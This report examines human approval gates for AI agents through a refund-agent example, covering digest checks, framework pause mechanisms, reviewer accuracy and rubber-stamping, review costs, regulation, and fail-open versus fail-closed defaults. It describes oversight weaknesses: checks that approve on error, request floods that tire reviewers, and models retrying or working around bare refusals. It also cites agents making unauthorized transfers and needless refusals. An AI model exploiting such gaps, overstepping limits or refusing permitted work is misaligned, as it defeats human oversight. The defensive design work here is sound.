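A flaw in the approval screen can also let a reviewer approve a step they never saw. TYPO3's *ADR-132*, a design record from the developers of a website management system, describes a test screen that sent back only the task's ID and a yes or no, so a reviewer could approve a pending step that the screen had never displayed. The main approval screen did check that the step was the one the reviewer had seen, but it did so before the system claimed the task, so the step could change in between.

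The developers' remedy was to use the same digest for both the display and the check. A digest is a short code computed from the pending step, and any change to the step changes the code. For the coat claim, it would cover the tool, the order, the decision, the amount and the account. The reviewer's answer includes the digest of what she saw, and the program compares it with the saved action's digest in the same operation that marks the task as answered. Using one operation also prevents two reviewers from both settling the claim. If the reviewer edits the action, the program computes a new digest from her version. Stripe's keys add some protection, because reusing a key with different parameters produces an error.

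Payment law applies the same principle to people who approve their own payments. *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, part of the European rules on payment services, requires that the payer know the amount and the payee, and that the approval code be specific to both. For a batch, a rule quoted in a European Banking Authority (EBA) answer to an industry question requires one approval to be specific to the total amount and the individual payees. In OpenAI's SDK, one pending approval can likewise cover several agent actions on a computer screen, such as moving the pointer and clicking, so the reviewer needs to see all of them.

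The retailer may also have to prove to an outside party, such as a bank, that a person approved an action. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) proposes a signed receipt that ties a person's approval to one exact action. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard.

### Work that continues in the meantime

While the coat claim waits, the agent can safely start on other customers' claims. It can also draft both possible replies to the coat customer, as long as it sends neither. But anything that depends on the expert's answer has to wait.

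Pausing for approval is easy to get wrong when an agent proposes several actions at once. Suppose it proposes to pay a refund and to email the customer that the refund is on its way, and both need approval. OpenAI's SDK lets a reviewer answer some requests and leave others pending, and the approved actions can go ahead in the meantime. If the reviewer approves the email first and then rejects the payment, the customer will have been told to expect a refund that isn't coming. The email step should require the result of the payment as an input, so that the email can't be sent first.

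When several requests are pending, the system also needs to match each answer to its question reliably. LangChain's default method takes a list of decisions in the same order as the actions, so if the review screen sorts them differently, a reviewer could approve the wrong refund. Its newer method, which LangChain recommends for new agents, gives each request an ID. But if a reviewer sends several answers together and one is invalid, the valid ones can take effect while still appearing as pending, and answering them again runs those tools a second time. LangChain advises checking all answers before sending them, or sending them one at a time.

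Rejecting an action doesn't undo work that the agent has already done. Cloudflare's Code Mode can reverse completed calls, but only where the developer has written a reversal. Some actions can't be reversed, such as sending an email that the customer has already read.

### What the frameworks supply

The three frameworks handle the pause differently:

| | LangGraph | OpenAI Agents SDK | Cloudflare Workflows |
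|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer adds a pause | An `interrupt()` call in a node, or a list of tools with an optional test | A `needsApproval` setting on a tool, either true or a function | A `waitForApproval()` call at a point in the workflow |
| What the framework saves | The agent's state, under a thread ID | The run's state, which the application can store as text | The results of completed steps |
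| Where the task resumes | At the start of the interrupted node | At the interrupted tool call | At the wait, with earlier results available |
| What the reviewer can return | Any simple data, or the four ready-made answers | Approval or rejection, with a message | Approval or rejection, with a reason |

Of the three frameworks, Cloudflare's has the most complete support for long waits. Its service could wait for an outside event, such as an approval, by April 2025, when *Workflows is now Generally Available* (2025) announced the feature. In Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a task can wait for months, and the sample code sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after 24. Another example requires several approvers and counts each person only once. All three frameworks leave the developer to decide what happens if no one answers.

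None of the three mechanisms computes a confidence score or sets a threshold. OpenAI's example `needsApproval` functions check whether an email's subject contains the word "spam" and whether a weather request is about San Francisco. LangChain describes its test as a way to decide based on a tool call's arguments. Both kinds of test are hard rules. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a sample for another workflow system, pauses if the proposed action is "deemed risky", which is also different from judging whether the action is right.

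A developer who wants a confidence gate has to connect the pause to a measure of confidence. In OpenAI's examples, the function receives the run's context and the tool's arguments. For the coat claim, the arguments would show a refusal on order 4417 but not the probability the model assigned to it. The developer therefore has to collect the token probabilities or repeated samples when the model proposes the action, turn them into a score, and save the score where the function can read it. The function can then compare the score with the threshold in one line of code. A product that advertises human approval may be able to pause a task without having any measure of confidence.

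### Storing answers and using them again

AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the times of the request and the answer, the operation, the decision and any further escalation. This record is enough to show who authorized a payment. To check later whether its threshold makes sense and how often its reviewers are right, the retailer also needs to save the score, the original proposal, the final action and how the claim turned out.

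Reusing an answer for another customer requires more care. The depot's reply about the coat settles one claim. If the depot also mentions that the driver left the whole street's parcels at the same building, the agent can cite that as evidence in other claims, with its source and date. That fact alone doesn't justify refunding everyone on the street, since some neighbours may have collected their parcels.

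A standing approval lets later actions run without review. The "always approve" option in OpenAI's SDK covers every later call to the same tool for the rest of a run, even if the run pauses and resumes. This may be tolerable for a look-up tool when each run handles one claim. But if a single run handles the day's claims, choosing the option once for `settle_claim` approves every later settlement in that run, whatever the amount or account. AWS calls approvals this broad "wildcard grants" and advises against them. It recommends making each standing approval revocable and limiting it to a specific command, form of parameters or resource. It also recommends either excluding high-risk actions or having someone reconfirm them at set intervals.

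A standing approval effectively sets the refund agent's threshold to zero for every matching claim, so the retailer needs evidence about that kind of claim. Suppose the agent keeps escalating claims for broken mugs because the photographs are poor, and reviewers have agreed with it on 299 such claims in a row. If they checked properly and future claims are similar, the error rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence. If a mistake costs $20, a $5 review then prevents at most 20 cents of expected loss. The retailer could reasonably approve refunds for broken mugs in advance, up to $20, to the original card, for three months.

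Ordinary code should decide whether a claim matches the approval, because a customer's message could lead a model to classify a broken television as a mug. The approval should also expire, and the retailer's random audit should include the claims it covers.

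## What the human reviewer adds

A confidence gate selects decisions for a reviewer but doesn't correct them, so its value depends on how often the reviewer is right about those cases. The refund retailer's cost calculations assumed reviewers were right 97% of the time on every kind of claim. Real reviewers may do much worse on the claims a gate selects.

Suppose the retailer has improved its agent, so that 880 of the day's 1,000 claims now pass the gate and 1% of those decisions are wrong. The other 120 go to reviewers, and the agent's proposal is wrong on 30 of them. The number of errors left at the end of the day depends on the reviewers:

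| Reviewers | Errors among the 880 | Errors among the 120 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or reviewers who approve everything | 8.8 | 30 | 38.8 |
| Catch every wrong proposal | 8.8 | 0 | 8.8 |
| Catch 70% of wrong proposals | 8.8 | 9 | 17.8 |
| Catch 70%, but also overturn 10% of right proposals | 8.8 | 18 | 26.8 |

Even perfect reviewers would leave 8.8 errors, in claims that are never escalated to them. Among the escalated claims, right proposals outnumber wrong ones by three to one, so overturning even a small share of the right ones adds many errors. Reviewers who caught 70% of the wrong proposals and overturned 23% of the right ones would correct 21 decisions and introduce 21 new errors.

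### Cases that are hard for people too

A blurred photograph or a missing record can confuse a person as well as a model. Suppose 40 of the 120 escalated claims depend on photographs too blurred to show any damage. Reviewers can only guess at those and get half of them right, while they still get 97% of the other 80 right. That makes about 98 right decisions out of 120, compared with 90 if the retailer had accepted the agent's proposals. The reviews cost $600 and prevent about $760 of errors, a net saving of only about $160. Requesting a better photograph would probably help more than a reviewer's opinion.

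To discover this, the retailer has to test its reviewers on the claims that the gate escalates, not on a random sample of all claims. If claims with blurred photographs were the only ones the reviewers found hard, they would get about 95% of a random sample right, compared with 81% of the escalated claims.

Escalation works when people and the model have complementary skills, meaning that people do better on the cases the model handles badly. Reviewers may know more than the model or be able to find out more, for example by calling a depot about a missing coat. If an operator shows them only the evidence the model saw and gives them no way to look further, there is much less reason to ask them.

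### Whether to show the model's answer

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested how people handle cases that a model has deferred. Participants decided whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The model classified images and took no actions, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about agents.

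The researchers first used past labels to find the range of model scores in which deferring to people would improve overall accuracy. They chose to defer 1% of images. On the collection they used to choose this range, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the model was right 97.2% of the time.

They then recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 deferred images. With some images, participants saw a notice that the model had deferred. With others, they saw the model's prediction, both messages or neither. Each person saw 20 images in each condition. The researchers had picked the images so that the model was right on exactly half. The participants' accuracy was as follows, where the two approximate figures follow from averages that the researchers give:

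| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice of deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Notice of deferral | 61.9% | about 59% |

All four figures are far below the volunteers' 96.1%. Part of the gap must come from the selection of images and from using different people, but a retailer that planned its gate on the higher figure would find its reviewers much less accurate than it expected. Showing people the prediction lowered their accuracy. Telling them that the image had been deferred raised it, possibly because people who knew that an image was difficult looked harder.

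The prediction lowered accuracy because people and the model tended to make mistakes on the same images. Without a prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the images that the model got right, but on only 50.5% of the others, which is no better than guessing. A correct prediction therefore had less room to help, since people often agreed with it already. Compared with no message, showing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, when it was wrong.

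If those two effects stayed the same size, showing the prediction would raise overall accuracy whenever the model was right on more than 63% of the deferred cases (8.7 / 13.8). In the experiment it was right on 50%. In the refund example the agent's proposals are right on 75% of the escalated claims, so showing them could improve accuracy by a point or two, even though reviewers would catch fewer of the wrong ones. This is a rough extrapolation from wildlife photographs to refunds, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results would hold for other data, other uses or more expert participants. Two specialists who took the same test also did better with the notice of deferral, but the messages affected them somewhat differently.

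Designers often estimate the accuracy of a combined human-AI system from past decisions by people who knew nothing about the model. Once a gate is running, reviewers may decide differently because they know a machine has already looked at the case, so these estimates may be wrong.

### Sharing work between doctors and models

Medicine has some of the best evidence that human experts and models have complementary skills, although the systems involved read scans and are not agents. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver fibrosis (scarring). The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced scarring, while the model was better at diagnosing early fibrosis. A separate model selected the scans that needed a radiologist, which reduced the number radiologists had to assess by 73.7% to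 92.0%. The combined system scored 0.92 on scans from the original source and 0.87 and 0.86 on two outside sets, using a measure similar to AUROC but for several ordered grades.

CoDoC, a system that Dvijotham and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds on the same idea. It uses the confidence score from an existing diagnostic tool to choose between the tool's answer and a clinician's. As in learning to defer, the choice depends on which has done better on similar cases, which for CoDoC means cases with similar scores. The refund retailer could make the same comparison by having reviewers decide a sample of claims in every score band, without seeing the agent's proposals.

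The largest randomized test of routing by score is MASAI, a Swedish breast cancer screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as in ordinary screening. In the other, according to Lund University, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

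*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) compared the groups' rates of interval cancer, which is cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026). That is roughly 82 cancers against 93, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial met its aim of showing that the AI group did no worse.

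Other results favoured the AI group more clearly. According to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), earlier analyses of the trial found that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Screening with standard reading caught 73.8% of the cancers that appeared by the end of follow-up. The published rates imply that screening with AI caught about 80%, a statistically significant difference. According to epocrates, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so the extra detections didn't come from calling back more healthy women.

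MASAI is strong evidence that a score can be used to direct scarce expert attention without harming patients. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram, whereas a confidence gate lets most decisions through with no human review. The score also measured the risk of cancer rather than the system's uncertainty about its own answer. And because the AI also marked suspicious areas on the mammograms, the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the routing.

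### Over-reliance and fatigue

A reviewer can fail simply by agreeing with the model, without making any visible mistake. Bondi and colleagues compared how often people agreed with the model when they saw only its prediction and when they saw no message. Seeing the prediction raised agreement by 8 percentage points on average, by 11.6 points when people were unsure of their own answer and by 4.5 points when they were confident. A gate selects doubtful cases, and people tend to be unsure about many of the same ones, so it may send reviewers the cases on which they are most inclined to follow a suggestion.

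Volume probably makes this worse. AWS warns that sending every agent action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals", though this is a vendor's advice, not an experimental result. It may happen because reviewers learn from experience how often proposals are wrong. After a reviewer has approved 200 sound refunds in a row, reading the next one carefully seems pointless. Gates that escalate too much create the same conditions. When no hard rule applied, most of the sales assistant LoMASA's calls to the manager were unnecessary, and a manager who got such requests every day might soon stop reading them properly.

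Approval rates don't show whether reviewers are paying attention. If 30 of 120 proposals are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 75%. A reviewer who approved 75% at random would have the same rate, but would on average let through 22.5 wrong proposals and overturn 22.5 right ones. That makes 45 errors among the escalated claims, 15 more than with no review. An approval rate close to 100% could mean either that the agent is excellent or that reviewers are approving proposals without reading them.

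#### An independent judgment first

One remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see what the agent proposed. For the coat claim, the reviewer would see the message, the order and the tracking record, and choose whether to refund, refuse or send another coat. The agent's proposal would appear only after the reviewer had chosen. The best evidence for this comes from the Serengeti experiment, where people did best when they knew that the model had deferred but not what it had predicted. That experiment hid the prediction completely, so it didn't test whether people should see it afterwards.

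Showing the proposal afterwards is still useful because disagreements identify claims that deserve a second look. The reviewers who catch 70% of wrong proposals and overturn 10% of right ones disagree with the agent on 30 of the 120 claims, and are right on 21 of these. If a colleague who is right 90% of the time decides those 30 again, 27 will be right. The extra reviews cost $150 and prevent six errors that would have cost $600. They don't correct the nine claims on which the reviewer and the agent made the same mistake.

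This procedure works less well for actions that can't be reduced to a short list of options. A reviewer can decide independently whether to pay a refund, but few would write a 40-line contract amendment from scratch to compare it with the agent's. For these actions, the operator might ask the reviewer for an independent answer on the two or three most important points, such as the price and the termination date.

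#### Seeded test cases

The retailer can also measure reviewers' attention directly by adding old claims with known outcomes to the queue. Suppose each reviewer gets 20 test claims a month in which the agent's proposal is wrong. A reviewer who catches 97% of wrong proposals would catch at least 18 of them about 98% of the time. A reviewer who catches 70% would reach 18 less than 4% of the time. At $5 a review, the test costs $100 per reviewer per month.

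Test claims should come from real mistakes that were hard to spot, because invented errors tend to be too obvious and make reviewers look better than they are. Some should instead have correct proposals, to measure how often reviewers overturn those. The program must recognize test claims and block their payment. Reviewers should know that the queue contains tests, because telling them is fair and may encourage careful reading. No experiment described here shows how long that effect would last.

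#### Workload limits

The earlier capacity calculations assumed a fixed six minutes per claim, but reviewers under pressure can go faster. If they spend three minutes per claim, the retailer saves $300 a day on 120 claims. The saving disappears if faster reading leaves three more errors a day. The retailer could test for this by giving the same reviewers different daily quotas for a few weeks and comparing how many test claims they catch.

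A limit on claims per reviewer protects accuracy only if the retailer also decides what happens to claims above the limit. Otherwise the backlog grows and reviewers again feel pressure to hurry. Raising the threshold to catch more errors can also backfire, because it sends reviewers more claims, most of which are sound, and leaves less time for the doubtful ones.

### What review costs

According to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), human oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of the variable costs of running a customer-service agent in banking, and fees for the language model's tokens account for another 20% to 25%. These shares leave out fixed costs, such as infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. People who write about the cost of agents often cite the oversight figure. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article in The Business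 Times by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, presents it as a finding about "a banking customer-service agent". McKinsey, however, gives it as a general statement about such agents, without naming a bank or explaining how it arrived at the number.

If the refund agent uses 20 cents of computing per claim, 1,000 claims cost $200 in computing, and 120 reviews at $5 each cost $600. Review is then 75% of the variable cost, even though reviewers see only 12% of the claims. These proportions are believable. The 12% review rate is within the 10% to 20% of runs that McKinsey would expect risk and other experts to review when an agent helps to sign up new bank customers.

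With these proportions, halving the price of tokens would reduce the variable cost by at most 12.5%, while halving the cost of review would reduce it by 35% or more. McKinsey therefore advises companies to redesign work so that fewer cases need a person and each review is simpler. For example, the refund agent could get the driver's location data automatically, so that many disputed deliveries would no longer need a call to the depot.

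Whether a company is spending too much on review depends on the errors prevented, not on oversight's share of the cost. If computing became half as expensive, oversight would rise from 75% to 86% of the refund agent's variable cost with no extra reviews. Reviewers who catch 70% of the wrong proposals and overturn 10% of the right ones prevent 12 errors a day, which saves $1,200 for $600 of work.

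McKinsey also estimates that agents could reduce the full cost of opening a bank account from $50–$150 to $10–$30, including the cost of two to four human oversight teams. This is an illustration based on standard benchmarks. It shows that savings can be large even when review is expensive, but not that any bank has achieved them.

Pan argues that banks should judge each human checkpoint by whether it catches serious problems or changes what the agent does, though some checkpoints may still be necessary for audit even if reviewers rarely intervene. A checkpoint where reviewers never intervene looks the same whether the agent makes no mistakes or the reviewers miss them all. An operator can find out which is true by adding test cases with planted errors, and should do so before removing a checkpoint for lack of interventions.

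### What regulators ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants, but probably not an agent that handles ordinary shop refunds. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

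Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision, and it sets no confidence threshold or minimum accuracy for reviewers. Its strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A confidence gate could be part of a compliant design for other high-risk systems, but the overseers would also need some way to examine and stop decisions that the gate doesn't send to them.

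These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the change that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

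Singapore has gone further in describing how a gate for agents might work. IMDA, the government agency for digital technology and media, acknowledges in its general framework for AI agents that people cannot practically oversee every workflow continuously at scale. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a more detailed proposal with banks and technology companies, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR).

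Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes its four components. The system first confirms the agent's identity against a register. It then retrieves the rules that apply to the proposed action from a repository of laws, company policies and customers' instructions. A "disposition engine" compares the action with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes, and a log that nobody can alter unnoticed records the decision. With an invented payment agent, the outcomes might look like this:

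| Outcome | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The action goes ahead | A monthly rent payment to a known landlord |
| Observe | The action goes ahead, with a flag for monitoring | A routine payment at an unusual hour |
| Escalate | A person reviews the action first | A large transfer to a new recipient |
| Deny | The system blocks the action | A payment that the customer's instructions forbid |

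A confidence gate has only the first and third of these outcomes. "Observe" could be useful for decisions just above a threshold, because it flags them for auditors without delaying the customer. According to Fintech News Singapore, the checks before an action cover the agent's identity and authority, the institution's controls and its risk thresholds. These are mostly what this report calls hard rules, but a bank could add a confidence threshold to its controls. A bank can have the agent produce a record before each action, or it can intercept the agent's calls with a gateway in front of its systems. A gateway also works for existing agents that the bank can't easily change.

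SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. MAS set out its expectations separately, in AI risk guidelines published on 7 October 2026. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, these apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, and institutions should have controls, including human oversight, in proportion to the risk.

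The guidelines take effect in two stages. According to Digital Policy Alert, the requirements for governance and risk management apply from 7 October 2027, and those for controls over a system's whole life cycle apply from 7 October 2028. Human control of AI systems is part of the later stage, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents.

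## Going ahead, stopping or asking: the trade-off between failing open and failing closed

Without a confidence gate, an agent that reaches a doubtful decision can only go ahead or stop. When certainty or the check itself is missing, a system fails open if it goes ahead with the action and fails closed if it blocks it. Agents that choose for themselves make both kinds of mistake. The example cases in *AgentAbstain* include needless refusals as well as the unauthorized $500 transfers. A gate lets the agent ask a reviewer, but the system still needs a default for when the confidence score or the reviewer's answer doesn't arrive.

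### Two actions at the same confidence

Suppose the refund agent is 90% sure of each of two actions. One is to reserve a replacement coat, which staff can release for $1 if nobody needs it. The other is to send $400 to a bank account, and the retailer can't recover the money if the account is wrong. If the agent fails to act when it should, the coat may sell out, which costs the retailer $10 on average, or the unpaid customer has to write again, which costs $30 in staff time and goodwill.

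| Expected cost | Reserve the coat | Send $400 |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead (10% chance of a wrong action) | $0.10 | $40 |
| Stop (90% chance of blocking a right action) | $9 | $27 |
| Ask ($5, and a 3% chance that the reviewer is wrong) | $5.03 | $17 |

The agent should reserve the coat without asking, but ask before it sends the money. If each day of waiting costs $2, the reviewer must answer within five days for asking about the payment to be cheaper than stopping. If the retailer expects a longer wait, the agent should stop at once and tell the customer how to reopen the claim.

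*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling agents, sets three conditions under which an agent needs no constraints beyond its ordinary goals: every action can be reversed without loss, no outside obligation applies, and errors in either direction do equal harm. It applies these conditions to each class of action rather than to the agent as a whole, so the refund agent could reserve coats freely while its payments go through a gate.

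### When the gate itself fails

A gate needs a scoring program, a reviewer and room in the queue, and any of these can be missing. The table below lists suggested defaults for the smaller shop, which receives 400 claims a day and has two reviewers who can together review 120 of them. A review costs $5 and an error $100, as before.

| Fault | Default | Price |
|---|---|---|
| One score is missing or unreadable | Retry once, then escalate | $5 for a review that the claim may not need |
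| The scoring service is down | Pay only for parcels that the carrier's own record shows as lost, up to a fixed amount; hold the rest for review | About 4 errors among 200 lost-parcel claims a day, and a wait for the others |
| A fact that a hard rule needs is missing | Act as if the rule applied | $5 and a wait |
| The reviewer doesn't answer | Send a reminder, ask a second reviewer, then close the claim without paying and tell the customer | $2 for each day of waiting, and perhaps the customer |
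| No reviewer is on duty | Take only reversible steps | A wait until morning |
| The queue is full | Let the agent decide the claims closest to the threshold | $2 for each damaged-item claim that skips review |
| The program can't tell whether a payment went through | Look the payment up before retrying | A few minutes of staff time |

Oracle, the business software company, gives similar advice on workflow agents. It recommends a limited number of retries for temporary faults, a controlled stop when the user lacks authority, and a safer partial result, such as a draft, when the agent can't complete the original action. It also tells developers to test every failure path before launch, and to check what the system did as well as what it told the user.

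Such testing is worthwhile because programs often fail open by accident. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a language model. They found 146 cases, across 30 systems, in which the program should have rejected an invalid reply but used a default or carried on as normal. For instance, the research assistant STORM asks a model to answer "Yes." or "No." to whether a topic is appropriate, but rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No". It therefore treats a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer as approval.

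Google's coding agent Gemini CLI has an optional check that uses a model to judge whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. The check allows the action if the request fails or the model's reply is empty or unreadable. Two later safeguards would block the action if the check reported an error, but it reports an ordinary approval instead. A confidence gate can go wrong the same way if the scoring program returns 1.0, or the last score it computed, when it fails. The scoring program should return an explicit error that the gate can recognize.

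*PolicyGuard* (2026), which checks developers' prompts to coding agents for confidential data, fails closed. It blocks the prompt if its classifier takes more than 10 seconds, returns an error or gives an unrecognized answer. The paper's reason is that a leak is irreversible, while a needless block only inconveniences the developer.

Failing open isn't always dangerous. Of the 146 cases that Weng and colleagues found, only 23 were technically exploitable, and a proper rejection would have helped against the attack in only one case, and only partly. But that part of their study was about security, so it doesn't show how often failing open causes ordinary mistakes, such as paying a claim that has no score.

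### When the reviewer doesn't answer

Designers disagree about how long an agent should wait. AWS considers an approval step without a time limit a mistake, because the agent can stall indefinitely. When the time runs out, AWS recommends asking another reviewer or a manager, or using a safe default, usually blocking the action. *SARC* ties the limit to the time in which a person can still change the outcome, and denies the action if the queue can't deliver an answer by then. It calls escalation without a limit "deferred autonomy". *ZeroGate* (2026), a proposed design for the software that runs agents, lets a system postpone a late request with notice, reject it or reassign it, but never approve it automatically.

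Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, objects that even refusing automatically means answering on the person's behalf. Joshi's own agent program waits until someone responds, but refuses at once if nobody is there to ask. Four of the five other programs Joshi observed also wait indefinitely, though this is based on memory and notes, and Joshi didn't record the versions.

For refunds, the two views are fairly easy to combine. The program can stop waiting and close the claim, but record that nobody answered rather than that a reviewer refused. It should also tell the agent which of the two happened. Joshi advises that every refusal name its source and state that the action did not happen, because a bare "denied" encourages the model to retry or look for a way around the refusal.

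A time limit doesn't always stop an action. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested agent frameworks and found that a tool could still take effect after the framework had reported a timeout. If the tool pays refunds, a customer may get a message that her claim has lapsed and then receive the money. One framework avoids this by not putting its own time limit on a tool it can't cancel.

### Four hundred claims in the queue

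At a threshold of 0.92, the shop escalates 200 claims a day, 80 more than its reviewers can handle. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes a way to review AI output with limited staff, gives the general formula for a backlog:

Q_{t+1} = max(0, Q_t + A_t − K)

Here Q_t is the backlog at the start of period t, A_t is the new work and K is the capacity. If the shop starts with no backlog, 400 claims are waiting after five days, and a new claim waits about 3.3 working days (400/120). Reviewing the claims in a different order can't stop the backlog from growing, so the shop has to escalate fewer claims or add capacity.

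Waiting also costs money. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models the cost of escalation as a fixed price per review plus a congestion cost that depends on queue length. At $2 per waiting claim per day, the shop's backlog costs $160 on the first day and $800 on the fifth. The next table compares waiting with other ways to handle the 80 surplus claims. Each cost is in addition to what the shop would pay to have all 200 claims reviewed promptly.

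| Policy | Extra cost per day |
|---|---|
| Let the queue grow | $160 on the first day, $800 on the fifth |
| Lower the threshold to 0.90, so that the agent decides 80 damaged-item claims | $160 |
| Refuse claims that expire | $4,160 |
| Let the agent's proposal stand on claims that expire | $1,280 |
| Add one reviewer and let the agent decide 20 damaged-item claims | $40 |

The figure for refusals assumes that 60% of the expired claims deserve a refund, which means 48 wrong refusals a day. Refusing an expired claim is a decision about the customer, made here without anyone looking at the evidence, even though it may look like failing closed. The agent's proposals are wrong on 24% of the escalated claims. If a wrong refusal and a wrong refund are equally bad, refusing every expired claim is worse than accepting the agent's proposals whenever more than 24% of the claims deserve a refund.

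If proposals stand when their review time expires, a fraudster could fill the queue with doubtful claims and wait. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a related attack, in which a flood of requests tires a reviewer into approving a malicious action. Lowering the threshold is safer because it releases the claims the agent is most sure about rather than those that have waited longest.

The shop could make waiting less costly before it decides a claim by telling the customer when to expect an answer and reserving a replacement. If this halved the cost of waiting, the backlog would cost $400 on the fifth day instead of $800. The queue would still grow by 80 claims a day, so these steps would help during a busy week but wouldn't solve a permanent shortage of reviewers.

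A third reviewer would cost $300 a day and prevent $420 of errors by handling 60 more damaged-item claims. A fourth would also cost $300 but would prevent only $140 of errors, because only 20 claims would be left to review. The shop should therefore hire only one more reviewer, even though it would need two to review every escalated claim.

The 400 claims already waiting need a separate plan. If reviewers have worked in order of arrival, about half of them are damaged-item claims, which the agent can settle as soon as the threshold drops to 0.90. Three reviewers could clear the other 200 in two and a half days, but two would need ten days, because new claims would leave them time for only 20 old ones a day.

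### Denial by default, and when stopping does harm

The classic argument for failing closed comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under their principle of "fail-safe defaults", access requires explicit permission, so anything the designer forgot stays forbidden. Levchenko was still using the principle to teach computer security in *Principles* (2017). Saltzer and Schroeder also argue that it makes mistakes easier to find, because people who are wrongly refused access soon complain, while wrongly allowed access may go unnoticed. Similarly, a company may not notice that it has refunded a customer for a parcel that later arrived.

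Massacci replies in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that this reasoning assumes a system meant to give people information. If such a system refuses a request, the user is no worse off than before. That doesn't hold for software that controls physical things. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, an attack cut a heating system's internet connection. The system kept rebooting to try to restore the connection until the heating shut down.

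The same problem would arise with an agent that sorts patients' messages at a clinic. If the scoring service fails and the program holds every message, a patient with chest pain waits along with everyone else. A better default would be to send all messages straight to the nurse on duty, even if most are routine.

Waymo's driverless taxis show how waiting for people can cause harm, although they aren't language-model agents and Waymo doesn't say whether a confidence score triggers their requests. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person for confirmation. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and delayed answers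 added to congestion. Fortune describes cars that stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

The backlog may not explain every stalled car, since the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). But the case shows why average demand is a poor guide to the capacity a gate needs. Waymo had found its confirmation procedure effective in smaller outages, but in this one a single cause led many cars to request confirmation at once. Similarly, a snowstorm could leave the refund shop with hundreds of disputed deliveries in a day.

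Waymo's response included both alternatives to asking. During the outage, it paused the service and directed cars to pull over and park, which was much safer than waiting in an intersection. Afterwards, it began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could proceed more decisively. Better information should reduce the need to ask without the added risk of simply telling the cars to ask less.

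### Hard rules and the benefits example

AWS's *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* combines a hard rule with a confidence threshold in an example about SNAP, the US food assistance program. The agent may approve a routine renewal if the household's income hasn't changed and the confidence score is at least 0.92. A second rule forbids the agent from approving any case in which income has changed. The rules are written in Cedar, where a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it. A renewal with changed income therefore goes to a caseworker even if the score is 0.99.

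A renewal with a score of 0.80 and no change of income also goes to a caseworker, but for a different reason. No rule permits the agent to approve it, and Cedar denies any action that no rule permits. The agent can't refuse benefits on its own, because AWS recommends sending all denials to people. So when Cedar blocks an approval, the household hasn't lost its benefits but has to wait. AWS notes that families lose coverage when an agency misses a renewal deadline, so a long enough queue could have the same effect as a refusal.

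The example is a design pattern with no reported results, and AWS doesn't explain why it set the threshold at 0.92. States face financial penalties if their error rate exceeds 6%. If the score is well calibrated, 8% of decisions scored at exactly 0.92 would be wrong, though the average error rate above the threshold would be lower. A state would have to measure that average on its own cases.

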